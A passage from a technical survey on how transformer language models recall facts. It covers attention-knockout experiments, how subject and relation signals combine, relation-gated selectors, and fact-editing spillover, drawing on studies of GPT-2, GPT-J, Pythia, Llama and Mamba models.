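for an earlier position $c$ of their choice, in every head of the chosen layers. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the final token then takes nothing from position $c$ in those layers. It can still read everything else, and the tokens in between can still read $c$.

The weights must still add up to one, so the other positions share the weight that the blocked position loses. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.2 to the subject and 0.1 to the relation, blocking the first token raises the subject's weight to 0.67 and the relation's to 0.33. A knockout therefore removes one source and amplifies the rest, which matters for some of the results below.

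### The relation arrives first

Geva and colleagues applied the method to about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. They blocked a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, moved the window through the network, and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking all the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the final token takes in the relation first and then the subject.

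The order held for window sizes from 5 to 21 layers. With a window of one layer, blocking the relation's tokens in GPT-2 XL made no significant difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. If so, a poor transfer in any one layer would do little harm.

The relation words need very little processing before the heads can use them. Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers frozen early-layer vectors for the non-subject positions, then counted extraction events (cases where an attention update ranks the model's answer first). With plain token embeddings at those positions, GPT-2 XL had an extraction event for 5% of prompts. With the vectors from after the first layer, it had one for 59%, compared with 68.2% in the untouched model. Freezing the subject's vectors early reduced extraction more. In "Beats Music is owned by", a gradient analysis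 shows that "owned" affects the answer only through the first few layers, after which the final token has apparently absorbed its information.

When every non-subject position was blocked, including the final token's own, GPT-2 XL had extraction events for 31.5% of prompts. The rate was 42.1% if the final token could still read itself and 39.4% if it could read everything except itself. The 39.4% is surprisingly low, because the residual stream carries the final token's own vector forward without attention. A drop in extraction events therefore doesn't mean an equal loss in the answer. GPT-J's rate stayed between 44.4% and 46.7% in all three conditions, so the split between the final token and the other relation words does not carry over to that model.

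### Word order and the first token

The size of these effects depends partly on whether the prompt starts with the subject or, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the relation. GPT models rely heavily on attention to the first token, whatever it is, and blocking that attention usually hurts the prediction substantially.

When Geva and colleagues separated their prompts by word order, blocking the relation's tokens did more harm in prompts that put the relation first, and the harm extended across all layers. They attribute this to the first position. When they repeated the experiment without blocking that position, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss in probability from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order, so the order of arrival is better supported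 than the percentages.

### Information that takes another route

Knockout blocks only direct attention from the final token to a word. If the final token has already received information from "owned" in layer 3, blocking "owned" in layers 10 to 18 has no effect, even though the model depends on the word. Information can also reach the final token through a token in between. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block a range of layers rather than one to reduce it.

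Leakage affects the two word orders differently. When the subject comes first, the relation's words can attend to it, so "is" and "owned" may hold facts about Beats Music. Blocking them then removes some of the subject's information along with the relation's, as with the head in Pythia-6.9b that reads an athlete's sport from the relation's tokens. This is probably not the main explanation for the relation's peak, which comes early, when the subject has gained few attributes. When the relation comes first, the name can attend to it, and the final token can get the relation from the name even if every other word is blocked.

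*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives an idea of how much information can reach the final token indirectly, though for a fact stated in the prompt rather than one from training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024), with details such as a pet's name, swapping the vector at the name's own position changed the answer completely, up to the late layers. Blocking the final token from reading that position removed only 0.59 of the gain from having the name in the prompt (uncertainty range 0.41 to 0.81), and did so only in the last window of layers. The rest passed through relay tokens.

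### Other models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the knockouts on three multilingual models: XGLM (2021), EuroLLM (2024) and mT5 (2020). They too used only correct answers. The subject's information moved to the final token in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL, but the relation did not strictly come first. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject tokens did the most harm in the early layers and kept doing harm until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the harm peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the late layers. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot trace the path of the relation.

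Mamba models also recall facts, but they carry information forward in a running state instead of choosing freely which tokens to read. Researchers can still rewrite their computation as a kind of attention and zero its entries to block information from chosen tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, using 672 facts that all the study's main models, including GPT-2, recalled correctly. Blocking the subject in layers somewhat past the middle did the same kind of damage in every model. GPT-2 depended on the relation's tokens in its very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers.

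Endy and colleagues also tested Llama 3 and Mistral. They list late flow from the subject, little need for the final token to attend to itself, and reliance on the first position as traits these models share with GPT-2. The list does not include early dependence on the relation.

Their Mamba results also show that the effect of blocking information isn't a simple measure of how much the model needs it. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the relation in the last layers first lowered the probability of the correct answer and then raised it sharply. Blocking the final token from itself over the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised that probability to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain why.

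### What the final token holds before it knows the subject

Moving vectors between prompts gives more direct evidence, because it tests what the final token contains. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023), which has 32 layers. They added noise to either the relation words or the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. At the final token, restoring vectors in layers 0 to 3 helped in neither case. Restoring them in layers 4 to 15 recovered only the effect of the relation, and from layer 16 it recovered both.

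Next they copied the final token's vectors from one prompt into another with a different subject and a different relation. Suppose the model is processing a question about the language of Japan and receives the vectors from a question about the capital of France. If those vectors hold only the relation, the model should answer "Tokyo". Wang and colleagues copied every layer up to a chosen end point, and moved the end point upwards:

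| Last layer copied | Answers for the new relation and the original subject | Answers copied whole from the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2–8% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

The ranges cover ten relations, including an athlete's sport, a person's religion and a product's maker. In the middle layers, the final token thus holds the relation in a form that works for other subjects. Every success in the second column is also a related-but-wrong answer to the prompt as written. For example, the model gives Japan's capital when the prompt is about its language.

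Fierro and colleagues did the same across languages. In one version, they kept the subject fixed and inserted the final token's vector from a prompt such as "France's capital is" into a prompt such as "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). When they did this in the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM frequently answered the English question in Spanish, which here would be "París". So in these two models the relation reaches the final token before the output language does, and both arrive before the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

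These experiments show that the relation at the final token controls which attribute the model extracts, and that putting another relation there is enough to cause the error. In both experiments, though, the researchers inserted the relation at full strength. When a model makes this error without intervention, the wrong relation may have reached the final token, or the right one may have arrived too weakly.

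### Edits that spill over to other facts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, place the relation at the last token that expresses it. Like Wang and colleagues, they added noise and then restored the outputs of single sublayers, testing 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over layers, restoring an output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points of probability, while restoring one at any other position recovered at most 0.06. GPT-J showed the same contrast. In Llama-2 (2023), the effect was tiny everywhere but still largest at the last relation token.

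In their prompts, that token is also the final token, which everything that affects the prediction has to reach. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the effect comes from the relation's words or from their position. Words placed before the subject, such as "The mother tongue of", had almost no effect when restored one at a time, possibly because no single sublayer carries enough of the relation.

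Liu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the vector at the final token. They collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that were on the list. This share rose from the first layer until about layer 36 of 48. On this reading, the relation reaches the final token as a growing number of candidate answers, members of the set R, rather than as an instruction about what to look for. The rank of the correct answer rose with the share, with a correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. Both quantities generally grow with depth, so a high correlation across layers is weak evidence that one produces the other.

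Liu and colleagues then tested their account by editing facts. An earlier method, ROME, changes one fact by altering an MLP in the early to middle layers so that it responds differently to the subject's last token. To see how this affects the subject's other facts, they added a test to CounterFact that queries an edited model about a different relation of the same subject and checks whether the old, correct answer still scores higher than the newly inserted one. Their method, RETS, alters an MLP later in the network, at the last relation token, with an added constraint to protect other subjects.

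| Percentage of checks passed | ROME, GPT-2 XL | RETS, GPT-2 XL | ROME, GPT-J | RETS, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same subject survive | 41.1 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 83.3 |
| The same relation for other subjects survives | 76.0 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 65.5 |
| The edit carries over to rephrased prompts | 96.4 | 71.5 | 99.0 | 74.2 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the inserted answer above the correct answer to an unrelated question in about 59% of checks. In one example, after an edit to make the model say that Lionel Messi is a native speaker of Chinese, it gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona, its answer before the edit. With RETS, it still gave FC Barcelona. Editing at the relation instead harms answers about other subjects. Without the added constraint, only 35.1% of the checks on other subjects passed in GPT-2 XL.

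The spillover shows that a sufficiently strong subject attribute can override the relation even when the prompt states the relation as clearly as before. "Weak" in the weak-arrival hypothesis therefore has to mean weak relative to the subject's attributes. However, the strength of the edited attribute is artificial, because ROME optimises the inserted fact directly, and ordinary training may never make an association that dominant. A successful edit also does not prove that the model normally stores the information at the edited location. Geva and colleagues mention work by Hase and colleagues (2023), who changed facts by editing locations other than those the usual tests identify.

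In the Messi example, the unedited GPT-2 XL continued "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Argentine". That is his nationality, not a language, so it looks like a related-but-wrong answer, unless the next word would have been "Spanish".

### Retrieval in the last layers

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the relation matters at the final token until late in the computation. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 (both 2024), Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL on invented facts, such as which actors star together in a nonexistent film. They then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen tokens and layers. Unlike a knockout, this leaves the earlier computation intact.

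Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, measured by whether the right name was among the top five predictions, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases one of the two positions was enough, so the final token could supply a fact that the model had not added to the subject's representation. In Llama 3 and Gemma, most of this ability came from the output matrices of the attention layers and from the MLPs in the last quarter of the network. It was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the models used for much of the evidence on knockouts and subject heads.

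Nief and colleagues also used questions whose last token is neither the relation nor its preposition, and retrieval still took place at the final token. This suggests the position matters more than the particular word, which Liu and colleagues' prompts could not show. But what Nief and colleagues call "relation information" is the new fact itself, so their results show where the model retrieves an answer but don't trace where information from the words "born in" goes.

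An MLP at the final token receives a vector that already mixes the subject with the relation, so unlike a subject head, it can respond to the combination. If newer models do more of their recall this way, a weak relation signal could lead to the wrong fact even where no head reads out an unrequested attribute.

### The weak-arrival hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a model gives a related-but-wrong answer when the relation's signal at the final token is too weak to outweigh a more prominent attribute of the subject. The signal strength needed to prevent this error depends on the strength of the competing attributes.

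In the Obama prompt, the relation signal has at least two parts: "the city of" sets the answer type, and "born" determines which city. If both parts were weak, the model might say "Democrat" or "president". If "city" reaches the final token but "born" does not, the likely answer is "Chicago". The averaged knockout results combine both parts with every other word outside the subject's name, so they can't show whether the part that separates birthplace from workplace is more easily lost. Blocking "born" alone, and then "city" alone, would begin to test this.

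All the knockouts above used prompts that the models completed correctly. They show that the model needs the relation's signal to answer correctly, but not that the signal is weak when the model answers wrongly. Geva and colleagues also recorded only how far the correct answer's probability fell, not which token became more likely. If blocking the relation made Chicago more likely than Honolulu, that would at least show that a missing signal produces this kind of error rather than another.

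A direct test would compare prompts the model completes correctly with prompts about the same subject that get a related-but-wrong answer. Researchers would have to confirm that the model knows each fact, for instance by checking that it answers correctly when the question is rephrased. If every prompt starts with the subject, the subject's representation is the same in all of them, so any difference must come from the text that follows. The hypothesis predicts that in the layers before the subject's information reaches the final token, the relation signal there is weaker for the prompts the model gets wrong.

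*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the signal with probes, small classifiers that work on internal vectors. It uses them to identify the type of relation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scores how much each token of the prompt contributes to the classification. Wang and colleagues' transplants could also test whether the relation arrived. A researcher could move the final-token vector from a failed prompt about Obama's birthplace into a prompt about someone else. If the model then names that person's birthplace, the relation had arrived well enough, and the error came from how the model handled Obama as the subject.

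Varying the prompt would also help test the hypothesis. If it is right, a longer gap between "born" and the final token, or a vaguer verb, should weaken the signal and produce more of these errors. The word-order results above come from correct answers, so they are only loosely relevant here.

The closest existing comparison of successes and failures uses analogies. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which require working out the relation from the first pair. They kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", so missing knowledge could not explain a failure. They also dropped analogies that the model could complete from "1984 is to" alone, because there the right answer was the one it most associated with the book. They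 compared 500 successes with 500 failures per model and report mainly on Qwen2.5-14B (2024).

Inserting the vectors into another prompt led the model to describe them in words. Descriptions of the vectors for "Jane Austen" and "1984" mentioned facts about those entities equally often in successes and failures, but named the correct relation much less often in failures. Weak arrival predicts this pattern, with the subject's attributes intact and the relation missing.

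But Lee and colleagues measured that gap at the names, not at the final token, and did not check whether the wrong answers were true of the third term under another relation. Unlike a prompt containing "was born in", an analogy never states its relation, so the model can fail to infer it. A missing relation did not explain all the failures, though. Replacing the first pair in the failures with one from a success changed the outcome in at most 38.4% of cases. In up to 38.1% of the remaining cases, the model answered correctly once the researchers altered its internal vectors to help the relation pass from the first pair to the second.

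## How subject and relation signals add up, and when the wrong attribute wins

Whether a weak relation signal causes an error depends on how the model combines it with the subject signal. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model mostly adds the two. The correct answer fits both the subject and the relation, so both signals raise its score. Paris and Belgium each get most of their score from one signal.

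### What the relation contributes

Subject heads supply the subject signal, and relation heads supply much of the relation signal. Relation heads attend to the words of the relation and raise many members of R at once. On the prompt "Fact: England has the capital city of", the most important relation head in Pythia-2.8b raised "city" and its variants most. London came eighth, Paris 25th, Delhi 31st and Dublin 35th. Relation heads raise some members of R more than others, but Chughtai and colleagues found that the members raised most barely changed when the prompt named a different country. London's high rank therefore doesn't show that the head responded to "England".

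A relation head often promotes a broader category of words than the relation calls for. For the sport Michael Jordan plays, the top relation head ranked "games", "roles" and "genres" highest, with soccer sixth, violin 28th and basketball 31st. It seems to promote things that a person can play. To check that such heads ignore the subject, the researchers inserted the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. For the sport relation, the model performed as well on average as before. For the country relation, the probability of the correct answer didn't fall, although its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

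The MLP layers at the final token do something similar with a broader range of words. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output favoured "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso), "Georgia" and "Eston", and France was not in the top 50. For England's capital, the top words were Budapest, Oslo and Birmingham, and London was not in the top 50. The MLPs raise the correct answer's score along with the others, but not specifically. This is only their direct effect on the scores. For some relations, they also had an indirect effect that depended on the subject, which the researchers did not explain.

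Mixed heads read both the subject and the relation. Splitting their output by source token shows two separate contributions inside a single head. These are the figures for head L23H22, again on the Eiffel Tower's country:

| Word | Score from the subject's tokens | Score from the relation's tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.176 | 0.416 | 1.589 |
| French | 1.229 | 0.305 | 1.531 |
| Paris | 1.081 | 0.347 | 1.427 |

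(The totals differ slightly from the sums because of the model's normalisation step.) The subject's tokens alone would put "French" first, and the relation's tokens move "France" ahead of it. But the relation raises "Paris" almost as much as "France", so in this head it does little to separate the correct answer from the related-but-wrong one.

### The additive account

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive when several components each raise the correct answer's score, they also raise the scores of noticeably different sets of words, and their sum favours the correct answer even if some components alone would rank another word first. They illustrate this with a test for divisibility by six that adds 1 if a number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of six, although neither check can identify them by itself.

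They speculate that training favours this design because several shallow circuits need fewer steps than one circuit that first works out the relation and then looks up the answer. Raising the scores of a few wrong answers also does little harm as long as the right one scores well above them, since the softmax exaggerates differences between scores.

To measure how much each mechanism matters, they subtracted the average score over the vocabulary from the correct answer's score and divided up the result. Across all prompts, subject heads contributed 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs 30%. They left out several components that lower the score, so these shares describe only what raises it.

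Relation heads and MLPs thus account for more than half of the score, but neither boosts the correct answer more than other members of R, so Belgium would get much of the same boost as France. France's lead over Belgium has to come from the subject heads and mixed heads, so a component's share of the score is a poor guide to its role in choosing between candidates.

The researchers also cut the direct path from each mechanism to the output scores, one mechanism at a time. They didn't remove heads outright because later layers often compensate, which can make the results misleading. The next table shows how much the loss rose after each cut. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so higher is worse.

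| Relation | Loss before removal | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
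| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Every removal increased the loss, by between 11% and 714%. Removing the MLPs hurt most for four relations, and removing the relation heads hurt most for two. Removing the subject heads hurt most only for macronutrients, and there only slightly more than removing the MLPs. For an athlete's sport, the original loss of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of about 51% for the correct answer, assuming natural logarithms. Removing the subject heads lowers this only to about 45%, while removing the MLPs lowers it to about 2%.

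Removing the MLPs may hurt so much because it makes all sports less likely relative to ordinary words, which would be little evidence of how the model chooses basketball over tennis. Like the knockout results, the loss also doesn't show which word became the top prediction, so it can't show whether a weaker relation signal leads to related-but-wrong answers.

### Subject information in the relation's words

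In Pythia-2.8b, a relation head's output hardly depends on the subject. It depends more on the subject in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where relation heads often boosted the right answer while attending only to the relation's words. For example, on prompts about sport, head L26H6 boosted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether facts about the player had already moved to the word "sport" by blocking attention from the relation's words to the player's name. L26H6 then raised the logits of the same set of sports for every player, without favoring the correct one. It was still the most important relation head for many of these prompts.

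The mixed heads of Pythia-2.8b show a weaker version of the effect. The researchers blocked all but the last of the relation's tokens from reading the subject, then measured the correct answer's rank in what each head wrote from the relation's tokens. The answer ranked lower in 11 of the 18 combinations of head and prompt, higher in 3 and the same in 4. The average fall was 167 places, but nearly all of that comes from one combination in which the answer already ranked about 22,600th. Without that combination, the average is about 9 places.

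A contribution that appears to come from the relation can contain information about the subject, because the vector at "sport" forms after the model has read both the name and the relation word. This matters for errors because a head at that position could take different facts from the subject depending on the relation word, which a head that only adds up separate contributions can't do. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether L26H6 gets its information this way, but they expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the ones they describe.

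### When the subject's lead is too large

The additive account gives an exact condition for a related-but-wrong answer. Let $\sigma_s(w)$ be the total that word $w$ gains from the subject $s$, and $\rho_r(w)$ the total it gains from the relation $r$, including the MLPs. Let $k$ be the strength of the relation signal, where 1 is normal:

$$\text{score}(w) = \sigma_s(w) + k\,\rho_r(w)$$

A wrong attribute $b$ beats the correct answer $a$ when

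$$\sigma_s(b) - \sigma_s(a) > k\,\bigl(\rho_r(a) - \rho_r(b)\bigr)$$

In words, $b$'s lead from the subject has to exceed $a$'s lead from the relation.

Suppose a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. With invented numbers, France scores $2 + 4k$, Paris scores $3 + 0.5k$, and Belgium scores $0.5 + 4k$.

| Relation strength $k$ | France | Belgium | Paris | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
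| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | France |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 | France |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | Paris |

France leads Paris by $3.5k - 1$, so Paris wins once $k$ falls below about 0.29. Belgium always scores below France because the relation signal raises both equally and the subject signal adds 1.5 more to France. If the subject signal were weak instead of the relation signal, Belgium would be a more likely mistake than Paris.

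The threshold may be higher in a real model, because a mixed head that reads less from the relation probably reads more from the subject. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the subject's contribution grows by a factor of $2 - k$ as the relation weakens. France then scores $4 + 2k$ and Paris scores $6 - 2.5k$, so Paris wins when $k$ is below about 0.44.

The condition can also hold with the relation signal at full strength, if something raises $\sigma_s(b)$ enough. This would explain why an edit that made GPT-2 XL call Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese also changed his club to one in Shanghai.

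### When both answers are cities

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and did most of her work in Paris. Suppose the prompt asks for her birthplace, but her name is more strongly associated with Paris. With invented numbers again, Paris scores $3 + 4k$ and Warsaw scores $2 + 4k$. Paris wins by 1 at every value of $k$, because both answers are cities and a stronger relation signal raises their scores equally.

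One could object that "born in" might raise Warsaw more than Paris. That could fix the answer for Curie, but not for everyone. Let $\Delta_s$ be the amount by which subject $s$ favours Warsaw over Paris, and $\delta_r$ the amount by which relation $r$ does. A model that only adds will answer "Warsaw" when $\Delta_s + \delta_r > 0$ and "Paris" when the sum is negative. To get both of Curie's cities right, it needs

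$$\Delta_{\text{Curie}} + \delta_{\text{born}} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{Curie}} + \delta_{\text{worked}} < 0$$

which means that $\delta_{\text{born}} > \delta_{\text{worked}}$. Now take someone who was born in Paris and worked in Warsaw. Both inequalities reverse, so the model needs $\delta_{\text{born}} < \delta_{\text{worked}}$. It can't satisfy both, so whatever numbers training finds, a pure sum gets at least one of the four questions wrong.

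Changing how strongly one head reads the subject doesn't solve this, because if the head writes both cities, the change scales them together. Separate heads for birthplaces and workplaces would help if the relation determined which one contributed. But then the relation would be selecting among the subject's attributes, and the model would no longer just be adding two separate signals.

The evidence for the additive account doesn't cover this case, since none of the ten relations in Chughtai and colleagues' data puts two attributes of the same type in competition. They think the sum may be enough to separate closely linked words such as "France" and "Paris", but that something more complex may be going on. The relation heads they catalogued also seem too broad to be the missing selector. Over 10,000 prompts, head L13H31 most often raised words for places in general, including "hometown",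 "headquarters" and "residence".

If the subject and relation signals simply add, a weak relation signal can explain a wrong answer of the wrong type, such as Paris when the correct answer is a country, but not a wrong answer of the right type. If models often confuse birthplaces with workplaces, either they failed to select attributes by relation or they never had a way to do so.

### A selector gated by the relation

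*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* constructs such a selector mathematically, then checks whether training finds something like it. The setting has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation matches every subject with one attribute from a shared pool of $N$. Any attribute can therefore be the correct answer for any relation, which is the extreme case of the Warsaw and Paris problem.

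The construction works as follows.

1. Each attribute gets a code, a list of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The codes can be chosen so that any two are easy to tell apart.
2. The vector for a subject consists of $R$ blocks. Block 1 holds the code of its attribute under relation 1, block 2 the code under relation 2, and so on.
3. The vector for a relation is zero except for one last entry, which holds the relation's number $j$.
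4. Attention adds the two vectors. The result contains all of the subject's attributes, along with the number of the relation that the prompt asked for.
5. An MLP lets block $j$ through and sets the others to zero.

The last step uses $f_\ell(j) = 2|j - \ell|$, which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for every other block. With $[\cdot]_+$ meaning that negative numbers become zero, the MLP computes

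$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \bigl[\mathbf{v}_\ell - f_\ell(j)\bigr]_+ - \bigl[-\mathbf{v}_\ell - f_\ell(j)\bigr]_+$$

where $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is the code in block $\ell$. For the requested block, nothing is subtracted and the expression returns the code unchanged. For the others, subtracting 2 or more from entries of $+1$ and $-1$ always gives negative numbers, which become zero.

In an example with Curie as the subject, relation 1 is birthplace, relation 2 is workplace, and the codes are shortened to two entries, $(+1, -1)$ for Warsaw and $(-1, +1)$ for Paris. If the prompt asks for relation 1, block 1 passes through as $(+1, -1)$, which is Warsaw. Block 2 has 2 subtracted from every entry and vanishes. The Paris block therefore never reaches the output, however strongly the model associates Curie with Paris in other contexts.

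The construction needs vectors of length $d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. If no two relations share an answer, the model needs no selector, and a length of $6\log_2(NR)$, here 96, is enough. Letting relations share answers therefore makes the required length grow in proportion to the number of relations. The paper also gives a version that replaces the MLP selector with one attention head per relation, where each head reads the subject only when the prompt specifies its relation. This is very close to the querying that Geva and colleagues describe.

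The researchers trained single-layer transformers on random facts of this kind, with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. The networks learned every fact when the vectors had a length of 128 or more, and 128 is far below the length the proof requires. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values and trained only the rest, learning 16 relations required vectors of length 512. For each relation, a simple linear map could read the correct attribute from the trained subject vectors almost perfectly. When the researchers changed a subject's vector just enough to swap its attribute under one relation, the network's answer for that relation changed to match, and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

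The most convincing test of whether the MLP stores facts or only selects them used facts that were not in its training data. After training, the researchers froze the network and drew a new set of random facts. They computed the subject vectors from which the linear maps would read the new attributes, then put those vectors into the network and changed nothing else. The network reached what the researchers describe as substantial accuracy. In the version trained with fixed random subject vectors, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. So in the first version, the facts are in the subject vectors, and the MLP can pick out the attribute for a given relation even when the facts are new.

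The researchers also made the vectors too short to hold all the facts and classified the errors. They use "gating failure" to mean a related-but-wrong answer, one that is true of the subject under another relation. A random wrong answer would be a gating failure 0.37% of the time.

| Subject vectors | Length | Accuracy | Share of errors that are related but wrong | Median rank of the correct answer on errors |
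|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 16 | 3% | 41% | 114 |
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Trained | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Trained | 64 | 99% | 70% | 2 |
| Fixed at random | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Fixed at random | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

With a vector of length 48, the network gave 36% of the probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other attributes combined. The blocks have to share space when the vector is short, so the selector lets through a mixture. This shared space may cause related-but-wrong answers even when the relation signal is not weak and no attribute has an unusually strong link to the subject.

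By the same mathematics, a damaged relation signal could also cause errors of the right type in a model with a selector. If the prompt asks for relation 2 and the signal arrives at half strength, the MLP receives the number 1 and returns the birthplace, Warsaw, in full instead of the workplace, Paris. This particular failure comes from coding relations as whole numbers, which a trained network needn't do. But it shows that a weak signal can make a model with a selector confuse the two cities, although it can't have this effect in a pure sum.

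### What one layer leaves open

Unlike real knowledge, the random facts have no answer types, so a component that only raises cities or countries would contribute nothing, and the experiment can't show how such a selector would work alongside the relation heads and MLPs in Pythia-2.8b. The random facts are also all equally common. Honolulu and Chicago would have equally strong links to Obama, so the model can't reproduce an error caused by one attribute appearing far more often than another. The researchers ran their causal tests only on these small networks.

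To get closer to real language, they also trained a single-layer model on about 184,000 sentences covering 42 real relations, such as birthplaces and company founders. It learned 99.4% of the facts in a sample. Linear maps read the correct attribute from the subject's initial vector 71% of the time on average, but only 52% after the layer had processed it. This suggests that real facts can produce a similar arrangement in the subject vectors. The researchers report no swapping or freezing test on this model, so the result doesn't show that a selector reads those vectors.

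It is also unclear whether large models run short of space. For Pythia-2.8b, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, the formula guarantees room for only about 21 relations if there are a million subjects. The real limit could be much higher, because the trained networks needed only about a ninth of the length that the formula gives, and a real subject has only some of the relations (a landmark has no mother tongue).

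Some evidence from pretrained models suggests that their processing depends on the relation. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small, L9H8, that passes the name of a country to the final token on questions about capitals. The correct capital is also among the words whose scores the head raises most, so it does part of the lookup itself. The head is mainly active on prompts about countries and inactive on other tasks. This pattern is consistent with selection by relation, but also with a head that responds to any country name. A better test would be whether it stays inactive when the prompt names a country and asks for its language.

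*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* tested probes that identify which of five relations a sentence expresses, using what the attention heads write just before the answer. Across three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, the probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right about 65% of the time using only what the heads read from the subject's last token, which suggests that this part also carries information about the relation. The prompts showed the model the whole sentence, with blanks for the names, before it reached the subject, so the subject's vector could already reflect the relation. The kind of subject could also indicate the relation, since a river and a singer rarely take the same ones.

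*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that parts of a model respond to the relation itself. The researchers studied Llama-2 (2023) at 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of 12 relations, they identified the 3,000 neurons (single units in an MLP) whose activity best distinguished prompts with that relation from prompts with others, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. They then tested the models on 50 facts with the same relation but entirely different subjects. Switching off the identified neurons clearly reduced accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. All prompts for a relation shared a template, but wording can't be the whole explanation, because switching off neurons found with English prompts also reduced accuracy in nearly all of the other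 five languages tested.

These neurons could raise the scores of all the answers to a relation, as the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b do, or they could select among a subject's attributes. The overlap between relations fits either reading. In the 7-billion model, the relations for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the father neurons also made answers about mothers worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may overlap because the two relations have many subjects in common. Both relations also take a person's name as the answer, so they pose the same problem as birthplace and workplace. If the neurons that the two relations don't share select between the parents, switching off only those specific to fathers should make the model name the mother when asked for the father. The researchers measured how often the answers were correct, but not whose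 names the model gave when it was wrong.

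## Linear relational decoders and how faithful they are

If a large model selects among a subject's attributes, it does so somewhere between the subject representation and the output. This part of the network contains many attention heads and MLPs, but researchers can treat it as a single function. They fix a relation, vary the subject, and look for a simple rule that turns each subject representation into the model's answer. For some relations, multiplying by one matrix and adding one vector is enough.

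### The idea and its estimation

The idea of representing relations as linear maps predates transformers. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix approximately gives the related concept's vector. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, they learned the vectors and matrices from examples by gradient ascent, and the method generalised well on a family relationships task.

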